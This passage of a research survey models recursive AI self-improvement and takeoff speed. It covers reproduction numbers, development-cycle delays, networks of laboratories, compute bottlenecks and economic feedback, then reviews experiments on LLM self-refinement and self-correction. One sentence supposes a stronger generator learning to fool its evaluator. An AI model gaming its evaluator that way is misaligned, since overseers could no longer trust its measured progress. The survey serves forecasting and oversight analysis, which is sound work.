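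The form of the equation is also uncertain. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research brings the same number of software doublings, whether the field is young or old. Forethought gives some reasons to expect this. Researchers try the easier ideas first, and a typical good idea improves efficiency by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Costs in aerospace, shipbuilding and solar panels have also fallen by a roughly steady fraction with each doubling of cumulative production. But that evidence concerns production rather than research, and Forethought describes its choice of equation as one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the models are misspecified and the data weak. A commenter doubted that better estimates of the returns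 were the right goal and suggested studying what keeps AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data.

The commenter has a point about timing, because the model starts when AI can already do all the research and so can't be used to predict when that will happen. Understanding the obstacles to particular tasks would help us estimate the date, but we would still need something like r to work out whether progress speeds up or slows down afterwards.

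### Gain, losses and delay

The r model assumes that every improvement in AI immediately helps with research. Inside a company, some of that help never reaches the next system, and the rest arrives after a delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this loss and delay to the loop.

His model measures capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps in capability are equal percentage cuts in cost. The pace of progress is then a product of three terms:

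pace = baseline × ease of further progress × boost from AI

The baseline is the pace that staff, money and computing power would produce without feedback. The ease of further progress depends on current capability and falls as research gets harder. The boost depends on what AI could do one development cycle ago, because an improvement must go through testing, training and deployment before it helps with research.

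Take a small improvement of 0.01 on the capability scale. Suppose the recursive gain is 3, which means that the improvement could make later research about 3% more productive. If half of this potential survives the development pipeline, the actual boost is 1.5%. Suppose research hardening is 2, so the same improvement makes the next advance about 2% harder to reach. The boost is smaller than the extra difficulty, and a system that is 0.01 ahead will gradually lose its lead. The reproduction number is the surviving gain divided by hardening:

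reproduction number = (surviving share × recursive gain) ÷ research hardening

Here the number is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2, or 0.75. If 80% of the gain survived instead of 50%, it would be 1.2, and the lead would grow. Changing the units of capability would change the gain and the hardening by the same factor, so whether leads grow depends on their ratio rather than their individual sizes.

This model reduces to the r model when there is no delay, capability is the logarithm of A, and the surviving gain and the hardening are constants L and B. The boost from AI is then A^L and the ease of further progress is A^(−B). Their product is A^(L − B), as before, and the reproduction number is L/B, which is r. A delay changes how fast a lead grows or shrinks, but the lead still grows only when the reproduction number is above 1.

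Burtsev calls the surviving share "operational closure", which differs from loop closure, the degree to which a loop runs without human review. The surviving share can be high even when people review every change, provided they work quickly and rarely reject anything useful, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system if the results fail their tests or never make it into a successor. If nobody uses the improved harness from the Kimi K3 run for AI research, the surviving share is zero, and so is the reproduction number, however well the edits worked.

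In this model, a change can produce recursive gain only if it becomes part of the system that does later research. With a fixed evaluator, the gain from the loop falls towards zero as the system approaches a perfect score on the test, even if research itself has not become harder.

### Fast progress and amplification

A company can make very fast progress with a reproduction number below 1. Suppose it triples its staff and computing power, which triples the baseline. A lead now produces extra research three times as fast, but the company also uses up the easier ideas three times as fast. The ratio between the two stays the same, so a reproduction number of 0.9 is still 0.9, and leads still shrink. Burtsev allows that extra computing power could also raise the number indirectly, for example by letting the company test more of the ideas its AI proposes, which would increase the surviving share.

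Acceleration is better evidence of amplification than speed is, but it can also have other causes. With a constant baseline and no delay, progress on the logarithmic scale accelerates exactly when the reproduction number is above 1. But if extra staff and chips raise the pace by 30% a year while hardening, after subtracting feedback, lowers it by 10%, progress accelerates even though the reproduction number is below 1. To identify amplification, we would have to remove the effect of the extra staff and chips, then compare the remaining gain with the hardening over several development cycles.

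The opposite mistake, missing that a system has passed the threshold, is also possible because amplification can be too weak to notice. Burtsev derives an approximate formula for how fast a lead grows just above the threshold. At the starting pace and hardening in his scenarios, with a six-month cycle and a reproduction number of 1.05, a lead would take about 170 years to double. If research went ten times as fast, it would still take about 24 years. Growth that slow would not be noticeable on a chart of benchmark scores.

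This makes the threshold less useful as a warning. A company could correctly measure a reproduction number of 1.05 and still have decades before the amplification mattered, unless the number kept rising. Takeoff speed depends more on how far the number rises above 1 and how long it stays there than on when it passes 1.

### Amplification that starts and stops

The reproduction number can rise and then fall as capability improves. Burtsev's scenarios set present capability at 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. Half of the potential gain survives at the start, and this share rises quickly towards 100% as capability improves. Hardening equals 2 divided by the remaining distance to the limit, so it starts at 2, reaches 4 halfway to the limit, and grows without bound as capability approaches the limit.

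In his weak case, the recursive gain stays at 3. At capability 0, half of it survives, and dividing 1.5 by a hardening of 2 gives a reproduction number of 0.75. At capability 0.2, about 88% survives and hardening is 2.5, so the number rises to 1.06. At 0.5, almost all of the gain survives, but hardening is 4, which lowers the number to about 0.74. The number is above 1, meaning the loop amplifies improvements, only between capabilities of about 0.11 and 0.30. The loop first strengthens because less of the gain is lost, then weakens because research keeps hardening when there is hardly any loss left to remove.

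The amplification in this case lasts about five years and, if we ignore the delay, raises the pace of research by less than 2% in total. But the system reaches the halfway point in 12.9 years, instead of 24 without feedback. Nearly all of this saving comes from feedback that offsets hardening, including when the reproduction number is below 1. Burtsev therefore gives the amplification too much credit in writing that this temporary effect leaves the system with a lasting lead. The pace of research never falls below about 90% of its starting level, whereas without feedback it would have fallen to a quarter of that level by the halfway point. A loop can thus save a lot of time while progress looks steady, without producing an explosion.

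Amplification can also restart if a new architecture or training method raises the paradigm's limit and opens up easier research. If this happened in the weak case at a capability of 0.5 and raised the limit from 1 to 1.5, hardening would fall from 4 to 2. The reproduction number would jump from 0.74 to 1.49 before the AI's capability changed. A single discovery can therefore push a system well past the threshold, even when capability and automation have been improving smoothly.

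In Burtsev's model, amplification ends because of the assumed fixed limit. If the gain stays finite and hardening rises without bound, the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1. The proof doesn't establish where the real limit is or how many new paradigms researchers will find, so the equations are consistent with amplification lasting until AI is far beyond human ability.

### The development cycle as a speed limit

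A better system can't speed up research before it exists, so the length of the development cycle limits how quickly leads can grow. At a reproduction number of 1.5, a lead becomes at most 1.5 times as large with each cycle, so it takes at least about 1.7 cycles to double, or about ten months if a cycle takes six months. Adding researchers or computing power within each cycle cannot shorten that time. The fastest possible growth rate is the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the cycle.

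Shortening the cycle can speed up growth more than many increases in feedback would. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a one-month cycle, a lead would double in about seven weeks. With a six-month cycle, the same doubling time would require a reproduction number of about 11. A company that wanted to slow a takeoff could therefore require a minimum time between an improvement and its use in research. This would not bring the reproduction number below 1, but it would give people more time to check each system.

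Burtsev keeps the cycle at six months in his main scenarios, which he considers plausible. Forethought would be most likely to dispute this assumption. Training a new model can take months, but more efficient software lets the same chips complete a training run sooner. Suppose the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many cycles would then fit into five years. In practice, some steps would stop getting shorter, but the example shows how much the result depends on whether the cycle shrinks.

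If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of the same quality in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's model, some of the software progress goes into faster training, and they find that their broad conclusions still hold. Safety tests and experiments that have to run for a fixed time also cause delays. These don't automatically get shorter when software improves, and they may end up taking most of the cycle.

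### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev then varies only the recursive gain. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, at a capability of 0.5. He places artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs substantially better on the same tasks, at 0.8. The reproduction numbers in the table follow from his formula.

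| Scenario | Recursive gain | Reproduction number at start | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI marker | Years to ASI marker | Years between markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
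| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the time from AGI to ASI much more than the time to AGI. In the smooth scaling scenario, where the reproduction number never gets close to 1, feedback brings AGI forward by less than three years and ASI by 22 years. The boost accumulates as capability rises, and a given boost saves the most time on the hardest research, which comes last. Two people whose AGI forecasts differ by only a few years could therefore disagree by decades about when ASI will follow.

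The numbers are illustrative. Burtsev chose the 24 years to AGI to match surveys in which the median expert expected it around 2050. He chose the recursive gain, the strength of hardening and the rise in the surviving share to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he notes that no direct measurements currently constrain them. The results also depend heavily on where the markers are placed. Without feedback, the gap is 72 years with the ASI marker at 0.8, but it would be 32 years at 0.7 and 192 years at 0.9.

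The two fastest scenarios also start above the threshold, with reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 3.75 in 2026, so in both, AI research is already strongly self-amplifying. If the true number is now below 1, these two rows deserve little weight as they stand. A gain that started low and rose later could still lead to a rapid transition, but the table omits that case because the gain is constant in each scenario.

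In the fastest scenario, the AGI and ASI markers are only 0.45 years apart, less than one six-month development cycle. AI's boost to research at any moment depends on what AI could do six months earlier, so throughout the transition from AGI to ASI, the boost comes from systems that had not yet reached the AGI marker. The scenario's speed comes from very strong feedback among these earlier systems, rather than from an AGI building a slightly better system and so on up to superintelligence.

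This result should make us cautious about the fastest row, which depends on weaker-than-AGI systems making research hundreds of times more productive and on a company doing that much research in parallel within a few months. Burtsev notes that limits on coordination and parallel work could constrain progress before the development cycle does. The scenarios leave out these limits and hardware limits, which he considers separately. In his version with several organizations, shared improvements can push the group past 1 even when every member is below it.

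### A proof of unbounded growth

In the models so far, a loop that passes its threshold may soon fall back below it. *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) makes the stronger claim that an AI agent's internal complexity grows without bound once it passes an information threshold. The agent has a context, which is the text or memory it works from. At each step, it combines the context with random variation based on its earlier outputs, produces a message and adds the message to the context. A formula scores each message by how much information it contributes. One possible score is the number of bits a compression program would save on the message.

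The main theorem assumes that whenever the context is larger than some threshold, every new message scores above that threshold. It also assumes that each step enlarges the context by at least a fixed multiple of the message's score. For example, if the threshold is 10 and the multiple is 0.5, every step adds more than 5 to the context once it is larger than 10, so the context grows without limit if the steps continue indefinitely.

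The proof is valid, but its assumptions contain almost all of the conclusion. Anything that grows by at least a fixed amount at every step and never shrinks will eventually pass any given size. This doesn't imply that it becomes more capable. An office archive that receives a box of papers every week grows in the same way without making its staff better at their jobs. The guaranteed growth is also only linear, so adding 5 increases a context of 10 by 50% but a context of 5,000 by only 0.1%. Recursive self-improvement would need later steps to add more than earlier ones, and the theorem doesn't require that.

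Ando gives several conditions under which the result fails. If the context has a maximum size, as it does for language models in practice, the agent must throw away old material and its context can't keep growing. If the amount added to the context rises more slowly than the information score, the proof no longer guarantees unbounded growth. If the agent always gives the same output for the same input, the loop can settle into repeating itself.

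The paper also includes a small experiment with Llama-3-8B, a language model that can run on a laptop. The model received its own output as input ten times. With random sampling, the text grew by about 22 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time and reached 218. Without random sampling, it stopped growing after two steps, at nine tokens. The experiment confirms that a random process can keep adding text where a deterministic one stops. But it measured only length, so nonsense would also have counted as growth. It did not test whether the model got better at any task, or whether growth changed at a threshold.

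The evidence for the threshold is weaker still. Ando claims that a context starting below the threshold will stay below it, but this does not follow from the assumptions. With a threshold of 10 and a multiple of 0.5, a context of size 9 that receives a message scoring 5 can grow to 11.5. A short sample program meant to demonstrate the growth replaces the context with 0 or 1 at every step, so the context never gets near the program's threshold of 10.

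The theorem has implications for takeoff speed only if a larger context makes the agent better at research, by more than enough to offset the research getting harder. Adding that assumption would bring back the condition that the reproduction number is above 1. Burtsev's model has the same condition, but leaves open whether a real system meets it and allows a system that meets it to stop doing so later.

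## Mathematical models of connected loops and bottlenecks

Improvements pass between AI laboratories, which read one another's papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and reuse the same software. A single reproduction number represents AI research as one loop, so Burtsev replaces it with a reproduction matrix, a table with one row and one column for each laboratory. The entry in row A and column B is the extra research productivity that A gets from a small gain at B, divided by A's research hardening. Each diagonal entry is a laboratory's own reproduction number.

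Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and each passes 0.3 to the other. A gain of 1 at an isolated laboratory would shrink to 0.8 after one development cycle. If both start with a gain of 1, each finishes the cycle with 0.8 from its own work and 0.3 from the other's, or 1.1 in total, so the gains stay equal and grow by 10% a cycle. This growth factor of 1.1 is an eigenvalue of the matrix. A matrix can have several eigenvalues, but the largest determines the outcome because its pattern of gains eventually outgrows the rest. Burtsev shows, for the case without delay, that the network amplifies small gains if the largest eigenvalue is above 1 and damps them if it is below 1.

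Transfer raises the largest eigenvalue only if it runs both ways. If A passes 0.3 to B and gets nothing back, the eigenvalue stays at 0.8, so B benefits for a while but the gains still die out. In this example the effect depends on the product of the two transfers, so 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other raise the eigenvalue as much as 0.3 each way. A laboratory that publishes everything but learns nothing from its readers can't push the network over the threshold, however useful its papers are.

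### Three networks of laboratories

Burtsev compares three hypothetical networks, using the same markers for AGI and ASI as in his single-loop scenarios. The table shows how many years pass before the first laboratory or bloc reaches each marker.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay (years) | Years to AGI marker | Years to ASI marker | Years between markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
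| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

In the closed network, the leading laboratory starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, the other two start below 1, and the three share little. In the open network, all three actors start below 1, but they share so much that the network still amplifies gains. The blocs in global competition also start below 1, and transfer between the leading blocs raises the largest eigenvalue to about 1.15.

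The open network puts in the least effort but gets from AGI to ASI soonest. It beats the closed network despite a longer delay and actors that are each weaker than the leading closed laboratory, so the sharing must account for the difference. The comparison with global competition is less clear, because that network has twice the delay. Burtsev chose all these values to separate the mechanisms, so they are not evidence of how much real laboratories learn from one another. The model does show a problem for anyone who monitors companies one at a time, since every company could correctly report a number below 1 while the industry as a whole was above it.

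### The same matrix inside one laboratory

Burtsev applies his matrix only to organisations, but we can also apply it to the generator, evaluator and research process inside one laboratory. To use invented numbers, suppose each component has a reproduction number of 0.6 alone and passes 0.25 to each of the other two.

| Component that benefits | From a gain in the generator | From a gain in the evaluator | From a gain in the research process |
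|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Evaluator | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Research process | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

If all three components start with a gain of 1, each finishes the cycle with 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1. The system is above the threshold, although no component comes close to it alone. If we cut the evaluator's links, the generator and the research process are left with 0.6 + 0.25, or 0.85, which is below the threshold, so gains die out. Making the loop bounded by fixing the evaluator has the same effect, because the evaluator then has no improvements to pass on.

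Coupling can therefore create a threshold that no component has on its own. The system reaches 1 when each link reaches 0.2. If better tools for sharing test results raised every link from 0.19 to 0.21, the system would go from 0.98 to 1.02, even if no component got better at improving itself.

This kind of amplification is easy to miss. Suppose only the generator improves at first, by 1. Over the next four cycles its gain is 0.6, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.50, and it takes about 12 cycles to get back to 1. An experimenter who watched only the generator would think the loop was fading, even though the total gain across the three components grows by 10% every cycle.

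An evaluator can help even if it can't improve itself. If its own number is 0 but its links stay at 0.25, the system stands at 0.98, compared with 0.85 when the evaluator has no links. Links can also do harm, but Burtsev's matrix has no negative entries to represent this. For example, a better generator might find ways to fool the evaluator. If a gain in the generator made the evaluator worse by 0.25 instead of better, the system would fall to 0.85, the same as without the evaluator.

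### Steps that stay slow

The matrix adds gains together, so a strong link can make up for a weak one. This is often not true of research steps. For example, a training run has to finish before anyone can study the resulting model, however quickly AI wrote the code.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the cost of waiting:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work left alone + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

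Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project would run only 5 times faster.

Once AI is fast, expanding its share of the work helps more than speeding it up further. If AI did the same 80 days' worth of work a hundred times faster, the project would take 20.8 days. If AI stayed ten times faster but took over another 10 days' worth, the project would take 19 days.

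Amdahl's law also weakens the feedback over time. At the start, AI's steps take up 80% of the project, so making them 1% faster speeds up the whole by about 0.8%. Once they run ten times faster, they take up only 8 of the project's 28 days, and another 1% speeds up the whole by less than 0.3%. Suppose the loop starts with a reproduction number of 1.5, all of its gain comes from speeding up these steps, and hardening stays the same. The reproduction number then falls below 1 when AI does its steps 3.5 times faster than at the start, which makes research as a whole only 2.3 times faster.

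This assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but researchers freed from the automated work can help with them. If having five times as many people cut the last 20 days of work to 4, the limit would rise from 5 to 25. Extra people might speed up reviewing results this much, but they won't shorten a training run.

### Computing power as a complement to labour

AI research needs labour and also computing power for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If it is 0, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra computing power. If it is between 0 and 1, extra labour always helps a little, but research output has a ceiling when computing power is fixed. If it is 1 or above, extra labour can raise output without limit, even when computing power is fixed.

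With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula is:

research output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ labour + 0.5 ÷ compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, so does output. Ten times the labour raises output to 1.82, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and unlimited AI labour would only raise it to 2. This is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work sped up.

A limit this low would rule out much of what single-loop models predict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) ignores compute and data bottlenecks for simplicity. In its model, the growth rate of software rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of software. If fixed computing power held research output to twice its starting level, and the return to research labour was at most 1, the growth rate could at most double before hardening slowed it.

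But the ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A ceiling of 512 would hardly matter for the first few years of a takeoff. So we would need a fairly precise estimate of the elasticity, not just evidence that it is below 1, to know whether compute will stop an explosion.

Better software can also raise the ceiling without new chips. If each experiment needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many, so compute counts as 2 in the formula and the ceiling rises to 4. This argument is weaker if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, because the larger experiments would use up the compute saved.

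A company also needs enough chips to run the AI it has developed. In a separate scenario, Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI, while the available supply grows by about 28% a year. In his weak amplification case, going from AGI to ASI takes 11.8 years, during which the supply grows about 19-fold. If the company has eight times the compute AGI needs when its software reaches that level, hardware never delays it. If it has only twice as much, its supply must grow another 50-fold, which takes nearly 16 years.

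That wait would be the same in his rapid transition case, where the software advances far enough in less than half a year. So if hardware is scarce, much stronger feedback may make ASI arrive only slightly sooner. To speed it up much more, the feedback would have to reduce the hundredfold requirement, which better algorithms might well do.

### More tasks or more output per chip

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress that single-loop models combine. Capability, in the paper's narrow sense, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training and experiments.

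Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 900 more, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives as much research as 360 people would do without AI. Unlimited AI efficiency would raise this only to 400, because 100 people would still have to do the other half. If AI could instead do every task at its present efficiency, the total would reach its maximum of 1,000, the company's combined number of human and AI workers.

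A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress. In Tadepalli's model, the condition for a single loop applies to two ratios, and both have to be above 1. The first is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The second is the same number for the limit that human tasks place on research. The lower ratio determines how growth behaves in the long run.

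Tadepalli's result weakens the argument that takeoff requires full automation. His model assumes that the human share of the work keeps shrinking as AI improves but never reaches zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving that share quadruples the limit. Progress can then accelerate indefinitely while people still do some of the work, provided their share shrinks fast enough. If AI never learns some core of research tasks, the assumption fails and the limit stops rising.

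### Feedback channels in one condition

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines several loops and bottlenecks in one model, drawn as a graph with arrows from inputs to outputs. In the basic version, researchers and AI capability improve algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute to produce AI capability. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage rise in the output when the input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up.

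Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability raises the flow of new algorithmic improvements by 0.5%. The strength of the core loop is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect later ones directly; suppose this adds another 0.4. In total, 1% more efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by only 0.8%, so the growth rate of efficiency falls. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth speeds up without extra researchers or chips, requires a total above 1.

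Without the core loop, 1% more efficiency would bring only 0.4% more improvement, so the growth rate would fall by 0.6% because of research getting harder. Dividing the core loop's 0.4 by this 0.6 gives the reproduction number described earlier, about 0.67, which is below 1, as expected.

Bottlenecks affect this condition only by weakening the arrows. If there are too few researchers, too few chips for experiments or too little compute to run AI researchers, a given rise in AI capability produces less algorithmic progress than it otherwise would. If data or training compute is scarce, better algorithms raise capability by less. A loop that satisfies the condition can therefore stop satisfying it once AI has sped up everything except the scarce input.

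According to METR's July note, the link from AI capability to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from research budgets. If a company spends as effectively as it can, each input's share of spending should match its elasticity. For example, if running AI researchers took 10% of the budget, 10% more AI labour would raise research effort by about 1%. Companies publish almost nothing about that share.

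### Spurts and narrow acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is very likely to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would probably cause growth spurts. Suppose two processes each make up half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that half may be very fast, but the total cost can fall by at most half. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of their maximum speed, it can get at most twice as fast.

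*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to very short loops. Such loops cover only a tiny part of the work that improves AI, so they would probably saturate quickly if the rest stayed the same. An agent that revises its own prompts every few minutes may run hundreds of cycles in a day and then have nothing left to fix until someone trains a better model.

Training compute can make progress stop and start in a different way, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further does nothing. If the company later doubles its training compute to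 20 and already has algorithms of quality 20 or higher, capability jumps from 100 to 400.

Evidence that recent algorithms have helped large models most suggests that this matters in practice. But companies may have found such algorithms partly because they were looking for them. While their compute was growing quickly, they had little reason to search for algorithms that work without more of it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for those instead and find them.

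An acceleration could also stay narrow. The core loop needs AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at medicine, law or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate includes only the narrow ones, so research could speed up dramatically while world output grew at its usual pace. This separation is probably too clean, since an AI looking for better algorithms might find one that learns any subject from very little data.

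### When output pays for more research

In the versions of the model so far, the supply of chips and data is fixed or grows independently of AI. In the fullest version, more capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data. The condition again depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, whose entries now link algorithms, data and three uses of compute (training, experiments and running AI researchers). Cunningham and colleagues reduce this condition to a requirement that the sum of three channels be above 1.

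The core loop in the example contributes 0.67. Suppose 1% more capability raises output by 0.25%, spending on chips rises in line with output, and 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.8%. The channel through training compute then adds 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20. Higher output also funds more compute for experiments and AI researchers. If 1% more compute for both raises the flow of algorithmic improvements by 0.5%, this channel adds 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. The total is 1.03, so the combined system accelerates even though the software loop would fizzle by itself.

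Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this approach to research in many sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. In their simple simulation, automating software research completely and other sectors by only 5% makes growth infinite within six years. We can't take the infinity literally, but the simulation suggests that slight automation elsewhere can add a lot to a strong software loop. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, which fits Tadepalli's result.

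Economic channels are slower than software ones because people have to build data centres, power stations and chip factories. In the example, the total is above 1 only because of these channels, so any acceleration would have to wait for construction. An AI company can run a smaller version of the economic loop by spending its revenue on more chips, without waiting for the whole economy to grow. But it has to buy them from an existing supply. If every AI company does this at once, part of the extra revenue will go into higher prices.

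## Experiments with bounded loops

Bounded loops make it easiest to measure whether gains grow or shrink from round to round, because a fixed evaluator scores every round on the same scale. In most of these experiments, the gains shrink within a few rounds. The amount of improvement before that point varies enormously. Some loops make the system's answers worse, while one took a system from random play to superhuman Go.

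### Revising an answer

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single language model wrote an answer, then critiqued and revised it up to four times. It could see all its earlier drafts and comments when revising, and its weights never changed. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

In one task the model had to write a sentence using up to 30 given words. The average score over three models went from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7, so the gains were 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0, each about half the one before. Gains that shrink by a steady fraction form a geometric series, which has a finite sum:

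total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − ratio of each gain to the last)

With a ratio of 0.5, the total gain is twice the first gain, and three rounds deliver seven eighths of that total. If the pattern held, the score in this task would level off at about 52. With a ratio of 0.9, the total would be ten times the first gain, and only a ratio of 1 or more would remove the limit. Gains on other tasks were less regular. In code optimisation, the score rose by 5.0 points in the first round and 0.9 in each of the next two.

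GPT-4's mathematics score barely improved, going from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the feedback, since ChatGPT commented that everything looked good 94% of the time when it reviewed its own solutions. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was more than five points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that revision could make reasoning worse. Their models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for at most two rounds and with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, then rose to 41.8%. GPT-4 was tested on 200 questions, so its second drop amounts to five answers. Still, every model finished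 below its starting score on every test.

Earlier researchers had reported gains on the same tests, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues got similar gains with this method, which raised GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems from 75.9% to 84.3%. But anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model to find them, and on a multiple-choice test the method lets the model keep guessing until it is right.

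Huang and colleagues also found a weakness in the required-words task from *Self-Refine*, where revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. When they wrote a clearer first prompt, the score was 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it. Part of the original gain therefore probably came from instructions that the first prompt had left out. Independent attempts can also be a better use of computing power than debate between copies of a model. With nine answers per maths problem, a majority vote scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%.

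### Recoveries and new mistakes

Revision corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both for 29 models with public weights on three tests. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. The change in accuracy is:

change = share wrong × recovery rate − share right × harm rate

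Llama-3.1-8B initially solved 17% of the GSM8K problems. It then corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy to 43%. On a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy still fell by about a point because it had started at 89%, with far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

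This equation gives one reason for gains to shrink geometrically. If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches a fixed level:

final accuracy = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

Each round closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, so the smaller Llama would go from 17% to 43%, 55% and 60% on its way to 65%, while the larger would fall from 89% towards 87%. Zhang ran only one round, so the later figures are an extrapolation. They are probably generous, because errors that survive a first review tend to be harder to catch, which would lower the recovery rate.

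Stopping at the first correct answer, as the earlier researchers did, brings the harm rate to zero and raises the limit in the formula to 100%. A model can get close to this without help if answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a long logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. One unaided revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. Revision turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong on these puzzles, compared with up to 13% on two broader reasoning tests.

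Google's Gemini Pro models, the strongest in the study, gained only one or two points on the broader tests, although they had plenty of room to improve. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards a first answer. If so, training now provides most of the improvement that this kind of loop used to add.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from correction with and without outside resources, though results were steadier when models could consult them. The 2023 finding was therefore too broad as a claim about all reasoning, but it holds up fairly well where a model can't easily check its own work.

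### Where revision settles

Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a longer series of revisions in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* They had nine models translate literary texts in seven language pairs and then revise their translations four times. The table shows scores for four of the models when they revised about a sentence at a time. The scores are out of 100 and come from an AI judge that counted errors.

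| Model | First translation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 67.6 |

Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and it was mainly in style. Professional translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first translation of each passage with its version after four rounds of revision. They found the revised version more fluent 76.5% of the time and the first more fluent 2%. For accuracy, they preferred the revision half the time and saw no difference in about a third of cases. In a larger human evaluation, translations by three of the four models tested became slightly less accurate after revision, even though their overall scores rose.

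The models were no more likely to change a word they had been unsure of than any other word, so unlike human editors, they did not seem to look for the weak spots in a draft. Tan and colleagues conclude that revision moves a text towards what the reviser would naturally write.

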